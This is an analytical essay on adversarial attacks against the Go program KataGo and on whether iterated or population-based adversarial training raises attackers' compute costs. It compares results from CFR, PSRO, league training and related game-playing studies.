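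Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the patched networks and brought its win rate back to 47% at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in the games on the project page *Early adversarial training* it built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. The new attack partly replaced the old one, and the adversary's win rate against the undefended 2022 network fell from 97.3% to 55.8%.

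Tseng and colleagues then attacked KataGo's December 2023 network in two ways. Counting from when cyclic positions were first added to its training, KataGo had by then trained on 3.3 times as much data as it had by May 2023.

- The *gift-adversary* started from an early version of the original adversary, one that didn't yet rely on rings. Tseng and colleagues hoped this would encourage it to explore, and it found the exploit in which KataGo gives away two stones.
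- The *continuous-adversary* started from the May 2023 adversary. Its name comes from its training, in which the researchers kept replacing the victim with newer KataGo networks over several months.

The researchers disclosed both attacks to Wu, who added positions from them to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift-adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the continuous-adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%.

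The continuous-adversary's win rate dropped faster than the original adversary's, which had fallen dramatically only after several hundred million training steps. KataGo had already trained on rings for a year, which may have helped. The continuous-adversary also builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, so a few examples may have covered most of what it does.

Tseng and colleagues trained the May 2023 adversary further against the newly patched network, producing the *big-adversary*, named for its large, oblong rings.

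The table lists these attacks, with the original one for comparison. "Added GPU-days" leaves out the compute used to train the adversary each run started from.

| Victim | Adversary | Starting point | Added GPU-days | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | Original cyclic adversary | Random weights | 2,223 | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 network | May 2023 adversary | Original cyclic adversary | 1,155 | 4,096 | 47% |
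| December 2023 network | Gift-adversary | Early version of the original | 1,697 | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 network | Continuous-adversary | May 2023 adversary | 1,098 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 network | Big-adversary | May 2023 adversary | 293 | 4,096 | 75% |

### Did the attacks get cheaper?

The three cyclic attacks on patched networks took 1,155, then 1,098, then 293 added GPU-days, and their win rates rose from 47% to 65% to 75%. Attacking seemed to get easier each time, even though KataGo kept training on cyclic positions.

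We can infer little about the victims from the drop from 1,098 to 293. At 65,536 visits, the big-adversary beats even the December 2023 network more often than the continuous-adversary does, so an attack on that network using less compute was probably possible all along.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the longer run was slowed by its curriculum as well as by an unlucky choice of shape. The continuous-adversary worked through 17 successive KataGo networks, and at one point the researchers had to cut the victim's search from 1,024 visits to 256 because unrepresentative games had made the adversary look better than it was. The big-adversary faced only one network, whose search doubled repeatedly from 16 visits to 1,024. The two runs also used somewhat different settings.

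The warm start can't explain this gap, since both runs began from the same adversary. It does complicate the comparison with the May 2023 run, which had to adapt an adversary that had never played against a patched network. Both later runs started with the benefit of that adaptation.

The big-adversary run used about a quarter as many GPU-days as the May 2023 run, but it took about 27% more training steps (213 million versus 168 million). The continuous run took 630 million steps.

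The two measures differ because a million steps took about 6.9 GPU-days in the May 2023 run and 1.4 in the big run (calculated). The May 2023 victim was a 60-block network, which, judging by its depth and width, needs roughly 2.3 times as much arithmetic per evaluation as the 40-block design. The 18-block victims need about as much compute as the 40-block ones. The May 2023 victim also searched with up to 2,048 visits during training, twice the big run's maximum. So at least part of the apparent drop in compute comes from a victim that took less compute to play against.

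Step counts are also an imprecise measure of cost. The May 2023 run crashed twice, and after one crash the adversary trained repeatedly on the same data, which made its win rate unstable for a while. Wang and colleagues say they used somewhat more compute than they needed to. They stopped because of a conference deadline, while the win rate was still rising.

The gift-adversary learned to drag games out with long ko fights until they hit the move limit, and at one stage 59% of its training games ended that way. The usual practice is to score such a game as it stands, so an adversary can benefit from stalling in a position it would lose if play continued. Tseng and colleagues first counted these games as losses, which cut the share to 22%. They then penalized them more heavily than ordinary losses, which cut it to zero. By then the training run had used 836 of its 1,697 GPU-days. A second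 attempt that avoided the problem from the start might take much less compute.

### Did the defense make attacks more expensive?

*Beyond the Board* concludes that new attacks on the defended programs take more compute than attacks on undefended KataGo. The later cyclic adversaries' compute totals can't confirm this, because each includes the original adversary's 2,223 GPU-days and would have exceeded that figure however weak the defense was.

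The gift-adversary allows a fairer comparison because it branched off early, when the original run had used only 164 GPU-days. Counting from random weights, it took about 1,860 GPU-days to win 91% of games against a victim using 512 visits. The original adversary was winning 94% against 4,096 visits after 1,206 GPU-days. Attacking the patched network took about 50% more compute, and produced an adversary that could beat only an opponent using far less search. This supports the claim in *Beyond the Board*, but it rests on one run of each kind, and the gift-adversary's run was clearly inefficient.

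Win rates suggest the same conclusion, since none of the later cyclic adversaries has matched the original's 97% at 4,096 visits. This doesn't prove there is a ceiling, because the big-adversary was also still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped its run. They stopped it once training against the victim's search had come to require a lot of compute.

They also suspect that the patches left KataGo with fewer weaknesses, which would push adversaries toward narrower attacks. The continuous-adversary's fixed shape fits that idea. The big-adversary is harder to explain this way, since it found a different shape with much less training, and that shape also works on older networks.

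The May 2023 adversary's win rate was rising by a roughly constant amount each time its training compute doubled. Wang and colleagues had estimated by eye that it might pass 90% at 4,096 visits after about 10,000 GPU-days. They noted that the win rate had risen much faster with compute against the undefended network, and thought it plausible that far more adversarial training could make finding an exploit impractical.

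On the same line, going from 47% to 75% would take about 3,600 more GPU-days (calculated). The big-adversary reached 75% with 293 GPU-days, against a different network that had trained on 4.7 times as much data since the first cyclic positions were added. That network took less than half as much arithmetic to run, but this explains only a small part of the twelvefold gap. The forecast was extrapolated from one troubled run and was a poor guide to how much compute the next attack would need.

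KataGo's first patch probably increased the compute needed to find an exploit, but there is no sign that later patches increased it further. A moderate increase could easily have been missed, because there is only one cyclic run per victim, and the continuous and big runs differed almost fourfold in compute for reasons that seem mostly unrelated to their victims. The published attacks also don't cover any network after the one from May 2024.

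### Copying the attacks by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on both teams, reproduced by hand all three of Tseng and colleagues' attacks on positionally trained networks. The project page *Positional adversarial training* gives the dates and annotates his wins, which were all against the December 2023 network.

| Attack | Date of the win | Victim's visits | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | March 2024 | 1 (no search) | Not reported |
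| Continuous | May 2024 | 512 | More than 20 |
| Big | July 2024 | 4,096 | 3 |

For the gift attack, Pelrine set up three places where KataGo might give stones away, and it did so in two of them. In some earlier attempts, KataGo gave him the stones but still won on points. At 256 and 512 visits, he could build the same positions, but KataGo didn't give the stones away. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to rate the move highly, but not enough to see what follows. How much it searches there depends on how attractive the moves elsewhere on the board are, and the trained adversary can probably balance those moves more precisely than a person can.

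The continuous attack needs an elaborate shape inside the ring, but building that shape wasn't enough. In Pelrine's one reported success, his decisive threat against the ring also threatened to cut off and capture its tail, so it looked like an ordinary profitable move. KataGo made the same mistake in that position when searching with 4,096 visits. The trained adversary doesn't seem to use this trick. It may exploit subtler blind spots that are easier to find with access to the victim's network. If so, Pelrine needed the trick because he couldn't see those blind spots.

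Copying the big attack was simpler. He aimed for a large ring, gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties so that KataGo would have to detect the danger early, and encouraged the ring to form an eye.

The attack that took less compute to find may also be easier to reuse, but Pelrine's practice confounds the comparison. He copied the big attack last, after more than 20 games of trying to trap the same network's rings. Luck could also explain some of the difference. If every attempt at either attack had the same chance of success, a split at least as uneven as 21 attempts and 3 would occur about a quarter of the time (calculated).

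The results show that a skilled person could still carry out cyclic attacks after the patches of 2022 and 2023. The December network predates the patch of February 2024, so the results don't show what that patch did. Pelrine used the December network even for the big attack, whose adversary had trained against the May 2024 network, so that he could compare its difficulty with that of his earlier attempts.

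## What did nine rounds of attack and defense cost each side?

KataGo's developer could add positions from a new attack only after someone else had found it. Tseng and colleagues found and fixed attacks in a loop called *iterated adversarial training*. In each round, they trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. They ran nine rounds, producing victims v1 to v9 and adversaries a1 to a9.

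The loop started from KataGo's undefended 2022 network, v0, and the original cyclic adversary, a0. A defended network, v1, trained against a0, a new adversary, a1, trained against v1, v2 trained against a1, and so on. No defended network trained against a9, which was used to test v9.

The victim plays whole games against the adversary, so nobody has to pick positions by hand or know much about Go, but it learns less from each game. Tseng and colleagues also used a much larger share of adversarial games than KataGo's few tenths of a percent, because they were willing to give up some strength in ordinary games.

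### How each round worked

During defense training, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and 82% against itself. A self-play game yields twice as much data, because the victim learns from both players' moves. Self-play therefore supplied about 90% of the data:

$$\frac{0.82\times 2}{0.82\times 2+0.18}\approx 0.90.$$

Tseng and colleagues chose that figure after training the undefended network on mixtures with 25% to 99% self-play data. With 80% or less, the network often became much weaker at ordinary Go. With 95% or more, it learned to beat the adversary more slowly.

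In these games, the victim used 300 visits per move and the adversary used 600, which took about the same compute for each side. The researchers stopped each defense run once the victim's win rate levelled off. They then picked a saved version by hand, preferring one where the versions before and after it also did well.

KataGo's training draws on a sliding window of recent data, which held 68 million rows when the defense began. The nine defense runs added roughly 64 million more rows (calculated from the number of training steps), so v9 was still training on games against a0. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this, but they think it helped each victim keep resisting the earlier attacks.

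The adversaries had a smaller data window and trained for longer. All the data from one round had left the window within the first 132 million steps of the next round, and even the shortest attack run lasted 150 million steps. In the first four rounds, each adversary trained against half-trained versions of its victim, then against the finished victim with an increasing number of visits. From the fifth round on, it trained only against the finished victim, beginning at 4 visits.

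### The cost of each round

The compute figures below are in V100 GPU-days, and the ratios are calculated from them. "Highest victim visits" is the most search the victim used while the adversary trained against it.

| Round | Defense | Attack | Attack ÷ defense | Highest victim visits | Why the attack run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 4 | 1,024 | Games had become slow to generate |
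| 2 | 16 | 439 | 27 | 1,024 | Games had become slow to generate |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 27 | 256 | Adversary won 75% of training games at 256 visits |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 149 | 256 | Slow progress, short of the same 75% target |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 72 | 32 | Slow progress |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 8 | 16 | Budget of about 250 million steps |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 25 | 64 | Budget, extended when progress sped up |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 10 | 16 | Budget of about 250 million steps |
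| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 12 | 512 | Longer run, as the test of v9 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | 18 | | |

Attack took 18 times as much compute as defense, mostly because the adversaries trained for 14 times as many steps as the victims (3,587 million in all, against 256 million). A step of attack training also took about 1.3 times as much compute as a step of defense training (calculated).

A likely reason for the difference in length is that the two sides had different tasks. The victim was already an excellent Go player and faced an opponent that kept using one strategy. The adversary had to find a strategy that worked against a victim that had just learned to stop its old one.

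The total ratio doesn't depend much on the accounting method. Counting the 703 GPU-days that the first attack used, instead of the corrected figure of 238, raises the ratio to 20. Tseng and colleagues think they could have saved 420 GPU-days in round 4, which would lower the ratio to 17. Counting only the attacks that the victims trained against, which leaves out a9 and adds the 2,223 GPU-days for a0, gives a ratio of 22.

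However, the achievements behind the 18-to-1 ratio aren't equal. A defense run counted as a success once the victim could beat one known opponent, which is much easier than making the victim safe.

### Why the rounds don't show a price trend

The compute needed for each attack mostly rose through round 5, while the amount of victim search the attacks could handle fell from 1,024 visits to 32. Attack compute then dropped by almost two-thirds in round 6.

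That drop resulted from the researchers' decision to limit training. After round 5 they no longer expected to reach high visits, so they trained each adversary for roughly 250 million steps, regardless of the visit count it reached. Under this limit, rounds 6 and 8 used 304 and 308 GPU-days and produced adversaries that had trained against opponents using no more than 16 visits. By contrast, the runs in rounds 1 and 2 ended because the attack had already reached 1,024 visits.

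Round 4 used so much compute largely because of its curriculum. The adversary first trained against an unfinished version of v4 at 128 visits. Against the finished v4 at 64 visits, it then won 3% of games and showed no sign of improving. The researchers trained it further against the unfinished version, but it still won only 5% of games against the finished one. It began to improve when they cut v4's search to 4 visits and increased it from there. Training against the unfinished version used 420 GPU-days that they could have saved.

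They also changed the victim during that round by switching on a rule for choosing moves that KataGo normally uses in matches but not in training. The adversary's training win rate fell, presumably because the victim played better. All later adversaries trained against victims that used this rule, so 64 visits in round 7 meant a stronger opponent than 64 visits in round 2.

In round 1, the researchers lost the timestamps when they copied the original adversary's training history, so old data stayed in the window for the first 122 of the 238 GPU-days. They think this probably slowed the run, although it may also have encouraged the adversary to explore.

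The defense figures are also hard to interpret. v1 stopped improving after 14 of its 61 GPU-days, and training continued for the other 47 in an unsuccessful attempt to reach a 100% win rate. In rounds 6 and 7, the machines produced games faster than the network trained on them, which inflated the compute per training step. v9's training run was longer than usual because it was the last. Its win rate against a8 stayed around 97% at 300 visits during that run, so the extra training made a difference only when v9 searched very little.

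### What the defender got for it

By the end of its training, each victim beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though win rates rarely reached 100%. It also beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. The victims remained easy to exploit with only 4 visits.

The protection didn't extend to the next adversary, since a9 won most of its games against v9 even at 4,096 visits.

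Tseng and colleagues describe how the attacks changed from round to round. All nine adversaries trap a ring, but they differ in its size and place and in the group of stones inside it:

- a1 puts a small living group inside the ring and gets the victim to form an eye.
- a2 puts a very large group inside.
- a4, a5 and a6 first surround some territory of their own, then let the victim invade it and cut off a small group at the edge.
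- a7 and a8 build inside groups that involve ko fights.
- a9 began with two kos but dropped them for a small diamond of four stones.

These variations don't make the attacks harder for a person to stop, but each one was partly a new problem for the victims. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains that a fight around a ring depends on the ring's size, what kind of eye it has, whether the group inside is alive, and how many liberties every group has, among other things, so the number of combinations is enormous. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play covers them reasonably well, whereas it rarely produces rings. Wu expects any one adversary to find one or two weak spots more or less by chance and stop there, because it gains nothing from finding others.

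If he is right, each round of the loop removes one or two of a very large number of weaknesses. Some rounds probably removed even less. Adversaries a5, a6 and a8 did poorly against victims with 16 or more visits, yet v6, v7 and v9 trained against them using 300 visits. A victim that already wins nearly every game has little to learn from its losses, and Tseng and colleagues doubt that training against such weak adversaries helps much. The three adversaries together took 1,474 GPU-days, or 29% of the attack total (calculated).

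The defense also made KataGo somewhat worse at ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues estimate v9 at 5,017 Elo with 4,096 visits, which is far above any human but 107 points below the undefended network. If doubling the search adds 110 to 150 Elo, v9 could match the undefended network with between 1.6 and 2 times as many visits (calculated). A defender who wanted the old strength back would need that extra search on every move, and the 282 GPU-days don't include it.

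Games against the adversary may not explain the whole loss, because Tseng and colleagues had also switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play to keep the code simple. These included handicap games and the quick searches that let it finish more games.

### What the 26% figure counts

Tseng and colleagues report that a9 used 26% as much training compute as v9. Both totals include most of the loop. v9's total starts with the undefended network (21,681 GPU-days) and the nine defense runs (282). It then adds the original adversary (2,223) and a1 to a8 (4,110), since v9's training depended on them. a9's total consists of the same adversaries plus its own run:

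$$\frac{2223+4110+1005}{21681+282+2223+4110}=\frac{7338}{28296}\approx 26\%.$$

The ratio includes 6,333 GPU-days of attack training in both its numerator and its denominator. This is a fair way to measure the compute needed to create each program, but it doesn't describe an actual contest between two parties, because an attacker wouldn't normally spend compute on the defender's training opponents or have access to them.

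An attacker who already had a8 would need only the 1,005 GPU-days of a9's last run. That is 3.6% of v9's total compute but almost 12 times the compute of v9's last run (calculated). Without a8, the attacker would have to find another way to attack v9, and a9 gives no direct information about how much compute that would take.

### Two attacks from outside the loop

Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two adversaries against v9 without using v1 to v8 or a1 to a9. The atari-adversary started from an early version of the original adversary, the same one the gift-adversary started from. The stall-adversary started from the finished version.

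Both won most of their games when v9 used 512 visits, but very few when it used 4,096.

The atari-adversary and the original adversary share their first 164 GPU-days of training, so their progress can be compared. By about 500 GPU-days, the atari-adversary was winning more than 60% of games against v9 at 256 visits. The original adversary took longer to learn to exploit the undefended network, so by this measure the network with nine rounds of defense was easier to break than the one with none.

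At 4,096 visits the order reverses. The original adversary improved slowly for a long time, then abruptly, and by 1,206 GPU-days it was winning 94% of games against the undefended network. The atari-adversary improved fairly steadily at lower visits, but its win rate at 4,096 had reached only 4% when its training levelled off at 1,401 GPU-days.

The early lead is weak evidence that the defense backfired, because the training settings had changed. Tseng and colleagues played 54% of their training games on the full 19×19 board, the size they use for testing, compared with 35% in the original run. They also matched the victim's settings to those used in tests. Either change could have made the atari-adversary learn faster. The new settings are a much less likely explanation for the gap at 4,096 visits, since they should have helped the attacker there too.

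The stall-adversary and a1 both started from the original adversary. Training the stall-adversary took another 211 GPU-days, and training a1 to attack v1 took 238. Both runs moved to a harder victim whenever the adversary won 75% of its games. The stall-adversary reached 512 visits and a1 reached 1,024, so the defense may have slowed the attacker somewhat. But after eight more rounds of defense, an attack that worked at 512 visits still took about as much compute as the first round's attack. The comparison is approximate because a1's figure is an estimate and the timestamp error affected its run.

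FAR AI, the non-profit institute behind the study, annotated one game on its project page, *Iterated adversarial training*. In that game, the stall-adversary keeps passing and doesn't place a stone until move 9. It isn't clear what the passes accomplish. They may produce positions unlike those in v9's training, or resemble the play of very early KataGo networks, which sometimes passed at random. They may also suit the long groups that the adversary tends to build near the edge, which give v9 many small, profitable moves to consider while the ring is in danger.

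When the adversary plays Black and passes first, v9 could pass too and immediately win on White's scoring bonus, but a default KataGo setting prevents this. With the setting off, the attack no longer works for Black, though Tseng and colleagues expect that an adversary trained with it off would have found a different attack.

FAR AI's annotated games may also help explain why a9 copes better with search. In the atari-adversary's game, v9 makes the fatal mistake at move 222 and loses the ring at move 223. In a9's game, the ring is already lost when the adversary completes its encirclement at move 193, but the capture comes at move 231, so a search has to look much further ahead to see it. In the stall-adversary's game, the ring is doomed soon after move 232, but the adversary waits until move 341 to capture it. It may have been able to capture much earlier, so the wait doesn't show how far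 ahead v9 needed to look.

### Path dependence

The three attacks on v9 show how much the compute needed for an exploit can vary when the victim stays the same. "Added GPU-days" again excludes the compute used to train the adversary that each run started from.

| Adversary | Starting point | Added GPU-days | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall-adversary | Original cyclic adversary | 211 | 5% |
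| a9 | a8 | 1,005 | 59% |
| Atari-adversary | Early version of the original | 1,237 | 4% |

All three adversaries trained against v9 with up to 512 visits. The largest run used almost six times as much compute as the smallest, but its adversary was no better at high visits. a9 took less compute to train than the atari-adversary and did far better, though it also benefited from all the compute used on a1 to a8.

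Tseng and colleagues explain such differences by *path dependence*. An adversary's starting point, the victims it trains against, their order, and chance can all determine which attack it learns. Once it has an attack that wins some games, training mostly refines that attack, even if a much better one exists. The atari-adversary kept some of the style of its starting point and levelled off, while a9 found an attack on the same network that worked at far higher visit counts.

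The same explanation probably applies to the weak middle rounds, in which the adversaries trained against v5, v6 and v8 failed at higher visits. Those three victims were still exploitable, since a9 beats every victim in the series at 4,096 visits, but a5 trained for 862 GPU-days without finding the weakness. During training, a9's win rate rose faster than a5's, so an effective attack on v5 may take longer to find than one on v9. With only one run per victim, the difference could also be bad luck.

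Progress within a run can also change suddenly. Tseng and colleagues had planned to stop a7 at 200 million steps, but at about 190 million, after 272 GPU-days, its win rate began to climb faster, so they let it continue to 372 million. With a slightly smaller compute budget, a7 would have been weaker, and v8 would have trained against that weaker version. Earlier win rates did not clearly predict this change or the original adversary's jump. The atari-adversary may likewise have needed only one more discovery to work at 4,096 visits when its training levelled off.

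### Using a9 against a different defense

a9 also wins 66% of games at 256 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it never trained on. At 4,096 visits it does worse than the continuous-adversary, which trained specifically for that network. Still, somebody who already had a9 could have won most games at 256 visits without any further training.

The reverse doesn't hold. The continuous-adversary won only 5% of games against v9, and the atari-adversary won 4% against the December network at 256 visits.

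One reading is that playing nine different adversaries protected v9 against more kinds of ring than a year of hand-picked positions did for the December network. Another is that a9 is the better attacker. It had 7,337 GPU-days of training, compared with 4,476 for the continuous-adversary, and it came from a series that had faced nine victims. The atari-adversary's result slightly favours the second reading, though a single case can't rule out the first. It could also beat v9 at 256 visits but rarely beat the December network, so an attack that works on v9 doesn't automatically work on the December network.

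None of the victims trained against the continuous-adversary, so it also provides an independent test of each round. Resistance to it improved steadily from the undefended network to v4, then levelled off, even though the attacks used to train v5 to v9 took 3,160 GPU-days (calculated). Further improvement may have been hard to detect because the continuous-adversary was by then losing nearly all its games.

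## Does training against many opponents change the balance?

In each round of the Go experiment, the victim played its new adversarial games against only the latest adversary. Researchers working on other games have trained agents against many opponents at once, hoping to leave attackers fewer weaknesses to find. Several of their methods come from game theory and provably approach an equilibrium in games small enough to work through completely.

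### What the theory guarantees

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, has the best-known guarantee. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports that CFR is widely regarded as the gold standard for solving hidden-information games small enough to represent in a table.

Two learners play each other repeatedly. A player's *regret* is how much more they would have won by using the best single policy in every iteration so far. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) keeps a separate regret for each move at each *information state*, which is everything a player knows when it is their turn. It then chooses moves in proportion to the moves' positive regrets. Keeping these local regrets low also keeps the player's overall regret low.

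Let $R_i^T$ be player $i$'s average regret per iteration after $T$ iterations. In a zero-sum game, the players' actual winnings cancel in the sum of the two regrets. What remains is what a best responder would win, once in each seat, against the average of the policies used so far. The exploitability of that average policy is therefore half the sum, and CFR's guarantee limits it:

$$\text{exploitability}=\frac{R_1^T+R_2^T}{2}\le\frac{\Delta M\sqrt{A}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

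Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and worst possible payoffs, $M$ is the average number of information states per player, and $A$ is the largest number of moves available at any information state.

Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, has 12 information states, or six per player. Each offers two moves, and a player can win or lose at most two chips, so the bound is $4\times 6\times\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{T}\approx 33.9/\sqrt{T}$. Guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 0.1 chips takes 115,200 iterations, and halving that to 0.05 takes four times as many, or 460,800. Each iteration of basic CFR goes through the whole game once, so compute grows in proportion to the number of iterations. The bound is a worst case, and CFR usually needs fewer iterations.

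The guarantee holds even against attackers with unlimited compute. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, an exploitability of $\varepsilon$ means that an attacker who plays both seats equally often can win at most a fraction $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ of games. Lowering that ceiling from 55% to 52.5% requires halving the exploitability, from 0.10 to 0.05.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover KataGo

Go has no hidden information, so every position is its own information state. There are about $10^{170}$ positions, so the bound stays above 1, the highest possible exploitability, until $T$ reaches roughly $10^{340}$.

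Versions of CFR for larger games replace the table with a neural network and learn from sampled games. Rudolph and colleagues explain that the simplest version has to reweight each sampled game by how likely it was, which makes the learning signal very noisy, especially in long games. A later version, ESCHER, avoids the reweighting but has to explore with uniformly random moves, so it may rarely reach important positions. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that solvers built to minimize exploitability also typically don't scale to games with complex combinations of moves.

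KataGo doesn't use CFR, and an update to its network for one position can change its play in other positions. Its developers release individual networks, whereas CFR's guarantee applies to the average of all policies used during training.

Self-play is also guaranteed to converge, but only if the learner approaches a best response to its opponent. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) gives three reasons why it might not: learning can settle on a policy that larger changes would improve but small ones can't, the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's self-play evidently fell well short of a best response, since it hadn't found the cyclic attack.

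### Keeping old opponents

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds up a collection of opponents. Each round has four steps:

1. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average scores in a table.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the small game in which each player just picks a stored policy. The result is a mixture, such as "policy 3 in 40% of games and policy 7 in 60%".
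3. Train a new policy to beat that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the collection.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection starts with only "always rock", training adds "always paper" and then "always scissors". The equilibrium mixture then uses each one third of the time, and no strategy can beat it on average.

Three policies are enough there, but a large game may need far more. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *NashPG* that in the worst case PSRO has to go through every deterministic policy, and the number of these policies grows exponentially with the size of the game. Until the collection is complete, a new policy might exploit the mixture even though none of the stored ones can. Similarly, the Go victim v9 beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds but lost to a9.

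Each policy added to the collection takes a complete reinforcement learning run, and the number of pairings to test grows with the square of the collection's size. The finished agent draws one stored policy at the start of each game, so it uses no extra compute per move. But the defender has to store every policy in the mixture or train another network to imitate the mixture, as Yu and colleagues do.

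### League training

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, used *league training*, in which several agents learn at the same time. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding et al., 2024) describes three kinds of agent. *Main agents* play against themselves and all earlier versions of every agent in the league. *League exploiters* train against all earlier agents. *Main exploiters* train only to beat the main agents, so the defender's training includes adversaries.

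Li and colleagues' version has one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the game. Three of every four learners therefore train to find weaknesses, and the compute they use counts as part of the defender's.

### Regularized learning

DeepNash, the program DeepMind published in 2022 for the hidden-information board game Stratego, doesn't need a growing collection of opponents. When two agents learn rock-paper-scissors by ordinary reinforcement learning, they tend to cycle through strategies, each switching to whatever beats the other's current one. DeepNash's method, *regularized Nash dynamics* (R-NaD), dampens this cycling by penalizing each agent for moving away from a fixed reference policy.

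For a single decision, this amounts to choosing the move probabilities $\pi$ that maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho),$$

where $q(a)$ is the average score after move $a$, $\rho$ is the reference policy, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\rho$. The solution gives each move a probability proportional to $\rho(a)\,e^{q(a)/\alpha}$.

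Suppose the reference gives each of two moves a probability of 50%, one move scores 0.2 higher, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The better move then gets a probability of $e/(1+e)$, or 73%. The penalty has kept the worse move at 27%, which an opponent might exploit, so the method makes the new policy the reference and repeats the process. If the scores stayed the same, the better move would rise to 88% in the next round and 95% in the one after.

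R-NaD uses the extra compute to repeat these rounds and to run the reference network alongside the current one. Since the agent still plays only against itself, the method is designed to reach an equilibrium without spending compute on a wider set of opponents.

### Training against one adversary, then against eighty

Before the Go results, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) had similarly attacked simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*. The robots had learned two-player contests by self-play. The adversaries trained for less than 3% as many time steps as their victims and won reliably through behavior that looks pointless. For example, in a game where the adversary has to stop the victim from getting past, it falls over and curls into a ball, and the victim loses its balance.

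Gleave and colleagues then trained a victim further against its adversary. The victim learned to resist that adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new one that beat it. Czempin and Gleave add that the retrained victim also did worse against its original, ordinary opponent.

They suspected that the victim had seen too few kinds of adversary, so they trained victims against populations of opponents. The opponents had the same design and goal and differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between the victim and the opponents, and each agent trained for 25 million steps. With $n$ opponents, the total number of training steps was $n+1$ times that of self-play.

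Czempin and Gleave attacked each victim with new adversaries and counted the training steps the adversaries needed to outperform it. They trained five victims per setting and attacked each one three times.

One of the games was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Against victims trained by self-play, the adversaries needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average, less than 60% of the number used to train the victims. Against victims trained with 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as many.

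The defender's training had meanwhile grown 81-fold, from 25 million steps to about 2 billion. It doubled more than six times while the training an attacker needed doubled once (calculated). Most of the benefit came from the smaller populations, as the differences between 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents were smaller than the gap between self-play and 20 opponents.

Czempin and Gleave consider this overhead often tolerable, because many attackers have little compute and a defender can limit how often outsiders query the agent. They also argue that more self-play usually doesn't help once an agent has converged, whereas a population gives the defender a way to use extra compute. However, they didn't train a self-play victim for 2 billion steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more opponents from that of more training.

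### How many opponents are enough?

The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only the defender knows which is the target. The other player, the aggressor, tries to reach the target and keep the defender away from it. Adversaries outperformed self-play agents only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which the players could send each other any of 50 meaningless symbols. A perfect player would ignore the symbols, but an adversary can learn to use them to confuse an imperfect player.

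With the channel in place, an adversary playing the defender's role scored nearly twice as much against a self-play victim as the victim's usual opponent did. Training the victim against just two opponents removed most of this weakness. An adversary then needed to train for at least as many steps as the victim had, and it gained little even with twice as many. Training against 4, 8 or 16 opponents was not clearly better than training against two.

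In Simple Push, using two opponents triples the defender's training, far less than the 81-fold increase in Laser Tag. Czempin and Gleave think this is because Simple Push allows only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag leaves more room for variation. If so, the number of opponents a defender needs depends more on the variety of possible attacks than on the size of the game. A defender in Go could then need very many opponents, because Wu expects an enormous number of distinct fights around rings.

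### Street Fighter

Li and colleagues compared population methods in *Street Fighter II*, with both players controlling the same character, Ryu. They first trained a single-player agent against the game's hardest built-in opponent, using the standard algorithm PPO, and then trained it further with five two-player methods:

- *Independent PPO* trains two agents against each other's current versions.
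- *Two-timescale* training does the same but makes one agent learn much more slowly.
- *Fictitious self-play* trains each agent against a random earlier version of its opponent.
- PSRO and league training work as described above, with PPO as the learning algorithm.

For each method, Li and colleagues took the agents with the highest Elo ratings, froze them, and trained a PPO exploiter against each. (Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), includes this work, but the experiments date from 2024.) In the table, numbers before the slash are for agents playing on the left of the screen, and numbers after it are for agents playing on the right.

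| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player PPO | Not listed | Not listed | 99% / 99% |
| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

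The single-player agent was easier to exploit than almost all the others, so practising against a learning opponent seems to help. It's much less clear that a larger population helps further. League training used about 14 times as many steps as independent PPO and produced players that were far stronger against ordinary opponents, but exploiters beat both about equally often, in 94% of games averaged over the two sides.

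The test may be unfair to PSRO and fictitious self-play because their theoretical guarantees apply to the whole mixture of policies, but Li and colleagues selected individual agents by rating. A single policy from such a mixture can be easy to exploit, like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors.

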